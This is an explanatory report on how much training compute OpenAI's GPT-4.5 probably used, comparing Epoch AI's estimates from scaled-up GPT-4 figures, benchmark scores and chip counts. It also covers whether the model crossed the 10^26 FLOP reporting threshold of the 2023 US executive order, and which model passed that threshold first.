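# GPT-4.5's training compute and the first AI models above 10^26 FLOP

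## What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large language model codenamed Orion internally, on 27 February 2025. It offered the model first as a "research preview" to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and to outside developers. OpenAI called it the largest model it had built but did not disclose how much computation it had used for training. Outsiders wanted that figure partly because it would show how far developers had taken the established method of improving language models, building them bigger and training them on more text, by early 2025. They also wanted it because a US executive order of October 2023 had required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to the government, and GPT-4.5 looked like a candidate to be one of the first models above that threshold.

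OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI development, many people expected GPT-5 as early as that November. GPT-4.5 came out instead, in February 2025. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that two former OpenAI employees said the company had originally meant the model, code-named Orion, to be GPT-5. According to Kahn, the model never showed an across-the-board jump in ability, and OpenAI apparently settled on a lower version number.

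On 12 February, OpenAI published a roadmap describing Orion as "our last non-chain-of-thought model", which Thompson reproduces in a running log of GPT-4.5 news. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a giant, expensive model", a phrase quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). The words "giant" and "largest" don't specify how many operations the training used.

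### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction at one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. Working out afterwards how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another four operations. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

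C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion active parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, N × D would have to be about 1,700 times larger.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The parameters in that part are called "active", and the rest add almost no computation for that token.

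OpenAI published neither N nor D for GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company can apply the rule. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Kahn relayed estimates of up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post from the time of the launch, guesses 5 to 7 trillion in total, with about 600 billion active if the model was as sparse as GPT-4. On those figures, using the total in the rule instead of the active count would overstate the compute about tenfold. The Interconnects guess can't serve as a check on the size of the run, because it starts from the assumption that GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute of GPT-4, then splits that increase into five times the parameters and twice the data.

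### Stages of training, and effective compute

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI calls it "unsupervised learning" because nobody has to label the right answers by hand. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5's post-training in its system card, the document on safety tests that it publishes with a new model. The company used supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. It also used new techniques for training a large model on data derived from smaller ones.

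Reasoning models go through a further kind of post-training, in which reinforcement learning teaches them to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 was not. Reasoning models use much of their computation when answering questions, and this does not count as training compute.

Better algorithms and data let a laboratory get the same performance from fewer operations. Researchers therefore also speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from these improvements. For example, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and adds that the rise in effective compute may have been somewhat larger. The distinction matters more for GPT-4.5, because nearly every quantitative claim OpenAI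 made about the model was some version of "ten times".

### The system card and its revision

The most specific of those statements stayed in the system card for a few hours. In the first version, dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI opened the chapter on dangerous capabilities by writing that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" but is the company's largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x".

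GPT-4.5 could be OpenAI's largest model without being a frontier model, which is one at the leading edge of what AI can do. In the sentence after the denial, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with its earlier reasoning models. GPT-4.5 also scored below o1, o3-mini and the research agent deep research on most of the tests in that chapter.

The tenfold efficiency figure is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4.5 reached a given level of performance with less than a tenth of the operations that GPT-4's methods would have needed. That does not establish how many operations OpenAI performed. OpenAI may instead have meant that the training run was ten times bigger.

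Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line within hours, for unclear reasons. VentureBeat described the first version as a leak ahead of the official announcement, and noted that the final card lacked the entire sentence, including the "10x". An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the line had turned out to be inaccurate, but that explanation leaves unclear which part was wrong. The efficiency figure, the only number in the document that bore on training compute, might still be true if the error was only in the word "frontier", but it is too uncertain to use in an estimate. The introduction to the current web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* calls the model "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and adds only that it "scales pre-training further" than GPT-4o.

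### The launch post and Mark Chen's interview

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), attributed the model to "scaling up compute and data, along with architecture and optimization innovations". It named the hardware only as Microsoft Azure supercomputers. Readers seized on a line near the end: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." Because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, DeepLearning.AI inferred that OpenAI had used "possibly 10x more" computation.

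The inference is natural but imprecise. OpenAI had stated only a general rule, without giving a figure for GPT-4.5 or naming a model to compare it with. DeepLearning.AI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the model then in everyday use, whereas the withdrawn sentence in the system card compared it with the original GPT-4. Those two models may have used different amounts of training compute.

OpenAI's researchers said in the launch livestream that pre-training had run across several data centres at once, according to VentureBeat. *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, a personal blog post, notes a remark about 7 minutes 40 seconds into the video that OpenAI had trained the model at low precision, meaning with numbers stored in fewer digits. The precision used could substantially change an estimate of compute based on the hardware, because Nvidia's H100, the main training chip of 2024,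 has twice the peak speed on 8-bit numbers that it has on 16-bit ones.

Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the fullest statement by a named person in an interview recorded hours before the release (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). Asked why the model was not GPT-5, Chen replied that OpenAI names its models by trend. Chen said the company can use earlier steps, such as GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, to predict the effect of "an order of magnitude of improvement in the amount of compute", and immediately added "and in efficiency improvements". According to Chen, the new model matched what the trend predicted for a 4.5. Asked whether returns had begun to tail off at this size, Chen said no, and placed GPT-4.5 at "that next order of magnitude".

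Chen's sentence can mean either that OpenAI used ten times the compute and had efficiency gains on top, or that compute and efficiency gains together came to a factor of ten. The Decoder's report on the same interview, *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, is also ambiguous, with its reference to an order of magnitude more "computing power and efficiency gains".

Kantrowitz also asked about reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the training several times. Chen said this was normal for all the company's large models, which its researchers often stop, examine and restart. So some of the time a cluster spent on GPT-4.5 may well have gone to computation that didn't end up in the finished model.

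### The April 2025 discussion

In April 2025 OpenAI released a video, "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", in which team members discussed the work. Two written summaries, Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* and ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* (2025), both give the goal as a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Neither summary gives a unit for "smarter", and there is no agreed one. The nearest measurable quantity is effective compute, because it rises with anything that makes the model better, including improved algorithms, which a count of operations leaves out.

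A speaker on the recording said that each whole number in the GPT series stands for "a 100x increment". Half a step would then be a factor of ten, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. This is compatible with Redwood Research's rough estimate that GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5, the previous half-step. The convention also agrees with Chen's explanation of the name, but it is hard to reconcile with what Kahn heard from the former employees. If they were right that OpenAI picked the number after seeing disappointing results, then "4.5" is evidence of how the model performed and only weak evidence of how large the run was.

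The team recalled that the project began about two years before the discussion, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming, and that they spent about a year on planning and trial runs before the training itself. These recollections put the start of training around spring 2024. The trial runs, some of them very large, do not count towards training compute as defined above.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the GPT-4.5 training run had to span several clusters because it needed more compute than GPT-4 had, and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". The size of a single OpenAI data centre is therefore not an upper limit on the compute available for the run. According to ZenML's summary, the run used tens of thousands of GPUs.

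Training speed also varied. Hardware failures were frequent early in the run and became much rarer later, and changes the team made partway through improved performance more than it had expected. Estimating compute by multiplying the number of chips by the number of days therefore requires guessing the average speed, which OpenAI never published.

A member of the team also said that OpenAI's research had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards it was short of some kinds of data. If good text was scarce, more of the extra compute probably went into parameters (N) than into tokens (D), but the remark doesn't establish the value of either.

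### Ten times what?

Suppose that "ten times GPT-4" is right in some sense. The possible senses are connected by one line of arithmetic:

rise in effective compute = rise in operations × gain in efficiency

If the tenfold figure refers to operations, GPT-4.5's training compute was ten times GPT-4's. If it refers to effective compute, it must be divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency between the two models to get the increase in operations. A threefold gain in efficiency would mean that GPT-4.5 used about 3.3 times as many operations as GPT-4, a twofold gain would mean five times as many, and a fivefold gain would mean twice as many. Ten times the operations with a threefold gain in efficiency would amount to thirty times the effective compute, much more than anyone at OpenAI claimed.

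The statements that OpenAI did not withdraw slightly favor reading the tenfold increase as effective compute. Chen mentioned efficiency in the same sentence as the order of magnitude, and the April goal concerned how smart the model was. However, the maxim in the launch post referred only to compute, and Chen's words could also mean a tenfold increase in operations. OpenAI credited "architecture and optimization innovations" for part of the result, so efficiency presumably improved. If the tenfold figure is effective compute, operations then increased less than tenfold, but OpenAI has not released the efficiency gain needed to calculate the increase. Based on common estimates of GPT-4's training compute, a 3.3-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 below 10^26 FLOP, while a tenfold increase would put it above.

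## How Epoch AI estimated the training compute

Without a parameter or token count for GPT-4.5, outsiders have to estimate its training compute indirectly. They can scale up an estimate for GPT-4, infer the compute from the model's test scores, or multiply the number of chips by the time they ran. Epoch AI has published inputs for all three calculations. The results range from about 6 × 10^25 to nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and most are above 10^26.

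### Scaling up from GPT-4

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI's "ten times" referred to operations, GPT-4.5 took about 2.1 × 10^26.

The figure for GPT-4 is also an estimate, based on hardware and training time, because OpenAI disclosed no more about GPT-4 than about GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so at full speed those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Epoch's figure is a third of that, which is an ordinary rate of utilisation. GPT-4's true compute would have to be less than half of Epoch's figure for ten times that amount to fall below 10^26 FLOP.

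The multiplier is much less certain. To reach 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5's training run had to use 4.8 times as many operations as GPT-4's. If OpenAI meant a tenfold rise in effective compute, the run reached 10^26 FLOP only if efficiency had improved less than about 2.1-fold since GPT-4. A larger improvement would not be surprising, because OpenAI had more than a year between releasing GPT-4 and starting the new run.

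There is one decent argument that the tenfold increase OpenAI's team described refers to operations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically raised training compute itself by around 100 times with each whole-number generation, so a tenfold increase in operations would fit a half-generation step like GPT-4.5. But the pattern comes from a handful of models, and GPT-5 broke it.

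### Inferring compute from test scores

In mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. When a developer had disclosed too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. This method, called benchmark imputation, relies on the fact that models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4, and marked the estimate "low-precision".

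Epoch first collected scores on tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It did this both for models with known compute and for the ones it wanted to estimate. For each test it then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of score against compute. The curve is low and flat for small models, climbs steeply in the middle, and flattens again as models approach full marks. In its simplest form it is

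S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where S is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and k and m are the steepness and midpoint that best fit the known models. Solving for compute gives

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(S / (1 − S))

So each test yields one estimate of C, and Epoch took the median across all the tests available for a model.

The flat top of the curve makes estimates for strong models less reliable. In the formula above, a one-point difference in score changes log C about five times as much at 95 per cent as at 50 per cent, so a few ambiguous questions on a nearly solved test can shift the estimate a lot. Taking the median limits the effect of any single test but does not correct a bias that affects all of them.

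Better training methods produce such a bias because they raise scores without adding operations, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates a newer model's compute. To reduce the problem, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because that model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high. GPT-4.5 came out in the same month, February 2025, so the same objection seems to apply. Taken alone, that objection would put GPT-4.5's true figure below 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

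The estimate could also be too low if GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size, perhaps because OpenAI was short of some kinds of data or because rivals put more post-training into their smaller models. Benchmark imputation can't distinguish a large model that performed poorly for its size from a smaller one that performed well. The 6.4 × 10^25 estimate therefore can't show how much GPT-4.5 benefited from its extra compute, because Epoch assumed a typical benefit to calculate the figure.

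Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out a model whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the rest, and comparing the estimate with the known value. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the known value (4.6 × 10^24 FLOP against 1.0 × 10^24), while the estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low (2.6 × 10^25 against 3.8 × 10^25). Across all trials, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

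If the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, GPT-4.5's training compute could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A factor of 5 would raise the upper end to 3.2 × 10^26. The reporting threshold is only 1.6 times the central figure, so the estimate is weak evidence that OpenAI stayed below it. The largest model that Epoch left out to check the curves used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the check provides little evidence of how well they work at 10^26.

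### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware estimate starts from Epoch AI's study of how OpenAI spent its 2024 computing budget, including the cost of final training runs. Epoch AI guessed the training FLOP for most models and converted them to dollars. For GPT-4.5, it calculated the cost from the cluster size, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour, explaining that it had more evidence about the cluster and duration than about the FLOP.

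Epoch's inputs, given as ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile, were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate of the same site. It thought that training had probably run from May to September. The study covered spending in 2024, so these months refer to that year.

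Those dates fit the OpenAI team's recollection that training started around spring 2024. Interconnects also judged that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4.5 long before its release, because the model's knowledge still stopped in 2023. That cutoff is weaker evidence than it seems, because training can start many months after the developer stops collecting text.

The conversion to operations is

C = chips × seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilisation

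where 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s is the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. The table shows calculations from Epoch AI's inputs, not figures that Epoch published. The middle row uses geometric means (the square root of low times high), which suit quantities that may be wrong by some factor.

| Case | H100 chips | Days | FLOP at 30% utilisation | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
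| Low | 40,000 | 90 | 0.9 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $130 million |
| Middle | 63,000 | 122 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | $390 million |
| High | 100,000 | 165 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 | $1.2 billion |

The middle case comes to 185 million chip-hours at about $2.12 each, or about $390 million. This is very close to Epoch's estimate of $400 million for the run, so a cost of $400 million implies roughly 2 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That cost is also plausible given OpenAI's budget, since it would be 8 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch estimated the company spent on computing for research and development in 2024.

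The low and high rows are more extreme than Epoch's percentiles because each combines two unlikely values. If the number of chips and the number of days vary independently, the 80 per cent probability range at 40 per cent utilisation is roughly 1.5 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the low case at 30 per cent utilisation is below the 10^26 threshold.

The estimate can be checked against GPT-4 without guessing the utilisation, as long as it was similar in both runs. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100s for 95 days would then equal about 790,000 H100-days. The middle case for GPT-4.5 is 7.7 million H100-days, or 9.7 times as much. This is close to the tenfold increase, which is some reason to think that OpenAI was talking about operations.

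This estimate depends on inputs that OpenAI never confirmed. Restarts like those Mark Chen described would have used up some of those days, and spreading a run over several sites can slow it down. These losses might bring the average well below 40 per cent. The number of chips is a bigger concern, because Epoch's later work on the Goodyear site suggests there were fewer.

### The Goodyear data centre

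Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, an entry in its directory of AI data centres, last updated in July 2026, gives the site's construction history. The first building opened in April 2023 with capacity for about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A second doubled this to 58,000 in January 2025, and two more raised it to 205,000 that September. The site therefore had capacity for about 29,000 H100-equivalents during the months when Epoch thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which is below the range in the spending study.

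An H100-equivalent here measures peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, works out how much power the computers can draw, and infers the number of chips from that, according to its *Methodology*. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. An error that large would allow Goodyear 41,000 chips, barely above the low case. Epoch also estimated when the buildings opened by interpolating between images, but the second would have to have opened more than three months before its estimated date to help with a run that ended in September.

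Goodyear's 29,000 chips would need 101 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, or 134 days at 30 per cent. Both periods fit between May and September, so Goodyear alone could have taken GPT-4.5 past the threshold, though not far past it. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform only 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 165 days, and would take 266 days to reach the middle estimate of 2.6 × 10^26.

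The higher estimates are therefore possible only if other sites supplied more chips, about 34,000 in the middle case. OpenAI used several clusters, so other sites did contribute, but the company hasn't said how many chips they had. It also hasn't confirmed that Goodyear was one of the sites, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a likely user.

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, separately estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov assumed that OpenAI had 100,000 H100s at Goodyear, and that many chips running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This agrees with Epoch's middle case, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates assumed that Goodyear was much larger in 2024 than Epoch now thinks. For Nesov's total to be right, about 70,000 of the chips must have been at other sites.

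### The effect of 8-bit training

The calculations above assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak doubles to 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation, every FLOP figure in the table would also double. The middle case at 40 per cent would become 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Goodyear alone would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days.

OpenAI's remark at the launch about low-precision training makes this a real possibility. Epoch AI also believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, but that is weak evidence of what OpenAI did in early 2024. A full doubling is unlikely even with 8-bit training, because developers usually keep the more delicate steps at higher precision and tend to achieve a smaller share of the chips' higher peak speed. Nesov allowed for both 8-bit arithmetic and extra sites, and put the highest conceivable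 total at 10^27 FLOP, which he called barely plausible.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, reproduces Epoch's rule that operations count equally at any precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore report up to twice the training compute from the same chips in the same number of days. This doesn't make the model twice as good. For GPT-4.5, the choice of number format affects the total about as much as the difference between using 30,000 chips and 60,000.

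### How Epoch's view changed

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published on 30 May 2025, Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 had been out for three months by then, but Epoch did not count it as above that threshold, which is consistent with the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the mid-2025 list.

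Even in that list, Epoch AI seems to have doubted its own estimate for GPT-4.5. In a note on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it speculatively estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, it grouped GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of possibly comparable scale. GPT-4.5 would probably not belong in that group if it had used only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

In an article of 26 September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 had "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. In a footnote, it said it expected GPT-4.5's training to have cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. The article gave no FLOP figure for GPT-4.5, but Epoch's other estimates allow a rough calculation. Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, a $400 million run would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch costed both runs on the same basis, such a run would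 stay below 10^26 FLOP only if OpenAI had paid more than four times as much per operation as xAI.

In the main text of the same article, Epoch used a lower, round figure of $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 to illustrate a point about post-training. At $2.12 per chip-hour, this buys 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.3 × 10^26 at 40 per cent. Half the higher cost figure is therefore still enough to reach the 10^26 threshold, though only just at 30 per cent utilisation.

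Epoch's general rules for its database imply more uncertainty than either of these calculations. According to Our World in Data, Epoch rates an estimate as "likely" when the method is sound but the inputs are less reliable, for instance when they come from the size of a data centre that Epoch tracks. The 90 per cent interval for such an estimate is a factor of ten each way, so an estimate of 2.6 × 10^26 has an interval from 2.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^27. Epoch rates an estimate drawn from models of similar ability as "speculative", with an interval of a factor of 31 each way.

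These intervals are general ones used for thousands of models, and there are reasons to narrow them for GPT-4.5. The low end, 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would make OpenAI's largest model barely bigger than GPT-4. It would also need only about 7,400 H100s running for 103 days at 40 per cent utilisation, whereas OpenAI's team recalled using tens of thousands of chips. At the high end, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which places GPT-4.5 below that figure.

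## The 10^26 threshold and the first models to pass it

### What the executive order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports from industry for national defence. Developers had to report if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The section did not ban such models or require a licence or approval to train or release them.

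The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or evidently meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. They had to tell the government about any current or planned training and about who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), and describe their security measures for both. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the federal standards institute NIST had written guidance on such tests, developers had to include any results on biological weapons, software exploits, tools for influencing events, and self-replication.

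Biden left the technical conditions to the Commerce Department and set defaults that would apply until the department defined them. The default for most models was training with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, again with 10^26 as the default. The department published a draft of those rules on 29 January 2024, according to *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

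The order had a separate threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. In H100s, that is

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips at 16-bit precision

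10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 51,000 chips at 8-bit precision

A cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at peak speed, or in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer could therefore pass the model threshold with a much smaller cluster by running it for longer. The Goodyear data centre had roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, which put it below the cluster threshold at either precision. OpenAI may well have had to report GPT-4.5 even though that data centre, which probably did much of the training, was exempt.

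### What the order left undefined

Biden's order did not specify a numerical precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could by itself trigger a developer's reporting duty. The cluster threshold had the same problem. When Goodyear grew to about 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, its peak was 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic but about half that in 16-bit.

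The order also did not specify which computation counted as training. The Commerce Department partly answered this in a proposed rule in September 2024. It defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power" (Federal Register, 2024) and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, so the definition includes post-training. But the department applied the threshold to each "training run", so it remained unclear whether a developer had to add its pre-training and post-training compute together.

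The department counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the 6 × N × D rule does. Developers had to leave out "sparsity", a feature that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The department also proposed dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, and raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The first change would have mattered for a run like GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI spread over several sites.

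Neither document dealt with synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. So if a model of the same size generated the whole training set, counting that computation would raise the total by a third, and a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would become 1.07 × 10^26. OpenAI used data from smaller models for GPT-4.5, which would have added much less. A similar question is whether to count computation discarded in restarts.

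These gaps hardly matter for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but they matter more for GPT-4.5 because some estimates of its training compute are within a factor of two of the threshold.

### Whether OpenAI had to report GPT-4.5

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 26 January 2024 | Commerce sends developers a mandatory survey |
| May to September 2024 | OpenAI probably trains GPT-4.5 |
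| 11 September 2024 | Commerce proposes a rule on quarterly reports |
| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes the order |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |

Trump revoked the order 38 days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably pre-trained the model while the order was in force. The reporting requirement covered planned training as well as finished models, so whether OpenAI had to report did not depend on the release date. OpenAI's team was already preparing the run by January 2024, when the Commerce Department sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models.

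The survey was a single round of questions. To make reporting continuous, the department proposed that companies notify it every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply, and expected the requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

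Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), closed on 11 October 2024, and a tracker of federal rules lists no final version. Trump revoked the order on which the department had based the proposal. So OpenAI may have answered the January 2024 survey, but the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

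No report from OpenAI appears to be public, but that is only weak evidence that the company didn't file one, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such reports unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The Commerce Department also did not name the companies it had surveyed. In the proposed rule, it estimated only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and said that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI was finishing the GPT-4.5 run that same month.

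The department's cited source for that remark was Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, from April 2024, which forecast that the leading models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The forecast was about right if it referred to training, but the first of these models were released in 2025.

### Which model came first

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, came out ten days before GPT-4.5 and is the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It rated this estimate "high-precision" and its GPT-4.5 estimate, which it inferred from test scores, "low-precision". For xAI's models, Epoch AI could use the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by the company and Musk. xAI had publicised its Memphis data centre, Colossus, and the 100,000 H100s in its first phase, whereas OpenAI never confirmed where it trained GPT-4.5.

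A rough calculation supports the conclusion that Grok 3 crossed the threshold. Epoch AI took 100 days as the typical length of a frontier training run in early 2025, based partly on Grok 3. Over 100 days at 30 to 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 2.6 to 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of that length would have stayed below 10^26 only if the chips had averaged less than 12 per cent of their peak speed.

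The exact figure of 4.6 × 10^26 is less certain. Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models* says that estimates with its best rating should be within a factor of about three of the true value. Dividing the figure by three gives 1.5 × 10^26, which is still above the threshold.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 before xAI trained Grok 3. Musk announced in early January 2025 that pre-training for Grok 3 was complete. If it took about 100 days, it began in late September 2024, around when Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run ended. So if GPT-4.5 did cross 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI probably trained a model above the threshold before xAI did, although xAI released one first.

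Other models may have passed 10^26 FLOP earlier. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro on 5 February 2025, before Grok 3, and Epoch AI published no compute figure for it, judging only that it was likely above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's dataset also covers only publicly known models, so it would miss a large training run that a company abandoned or kept for internal use.

The evidence is clearer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From the cost, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The top of that range reaches the threshold, but Anthropic knew the true figure and had no obvious reason to understate it. OpenAI has never made a comparable statement about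 GPT-4.5.

### The models that followed

Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labelled the figure "speculative". Epoch thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and reasoned that Opus 4 had almost certainly used more because it was a larger model. It put the true figure for Opus 4 at probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The geometric mean of that range is exactly 10^26, so Opus 4 is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

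xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. It derived the hours from what it knew of Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up, and it warned that the company's public statements "are often vague". An error in the Grok 3 estimate would therefore carry over to Grok 4.

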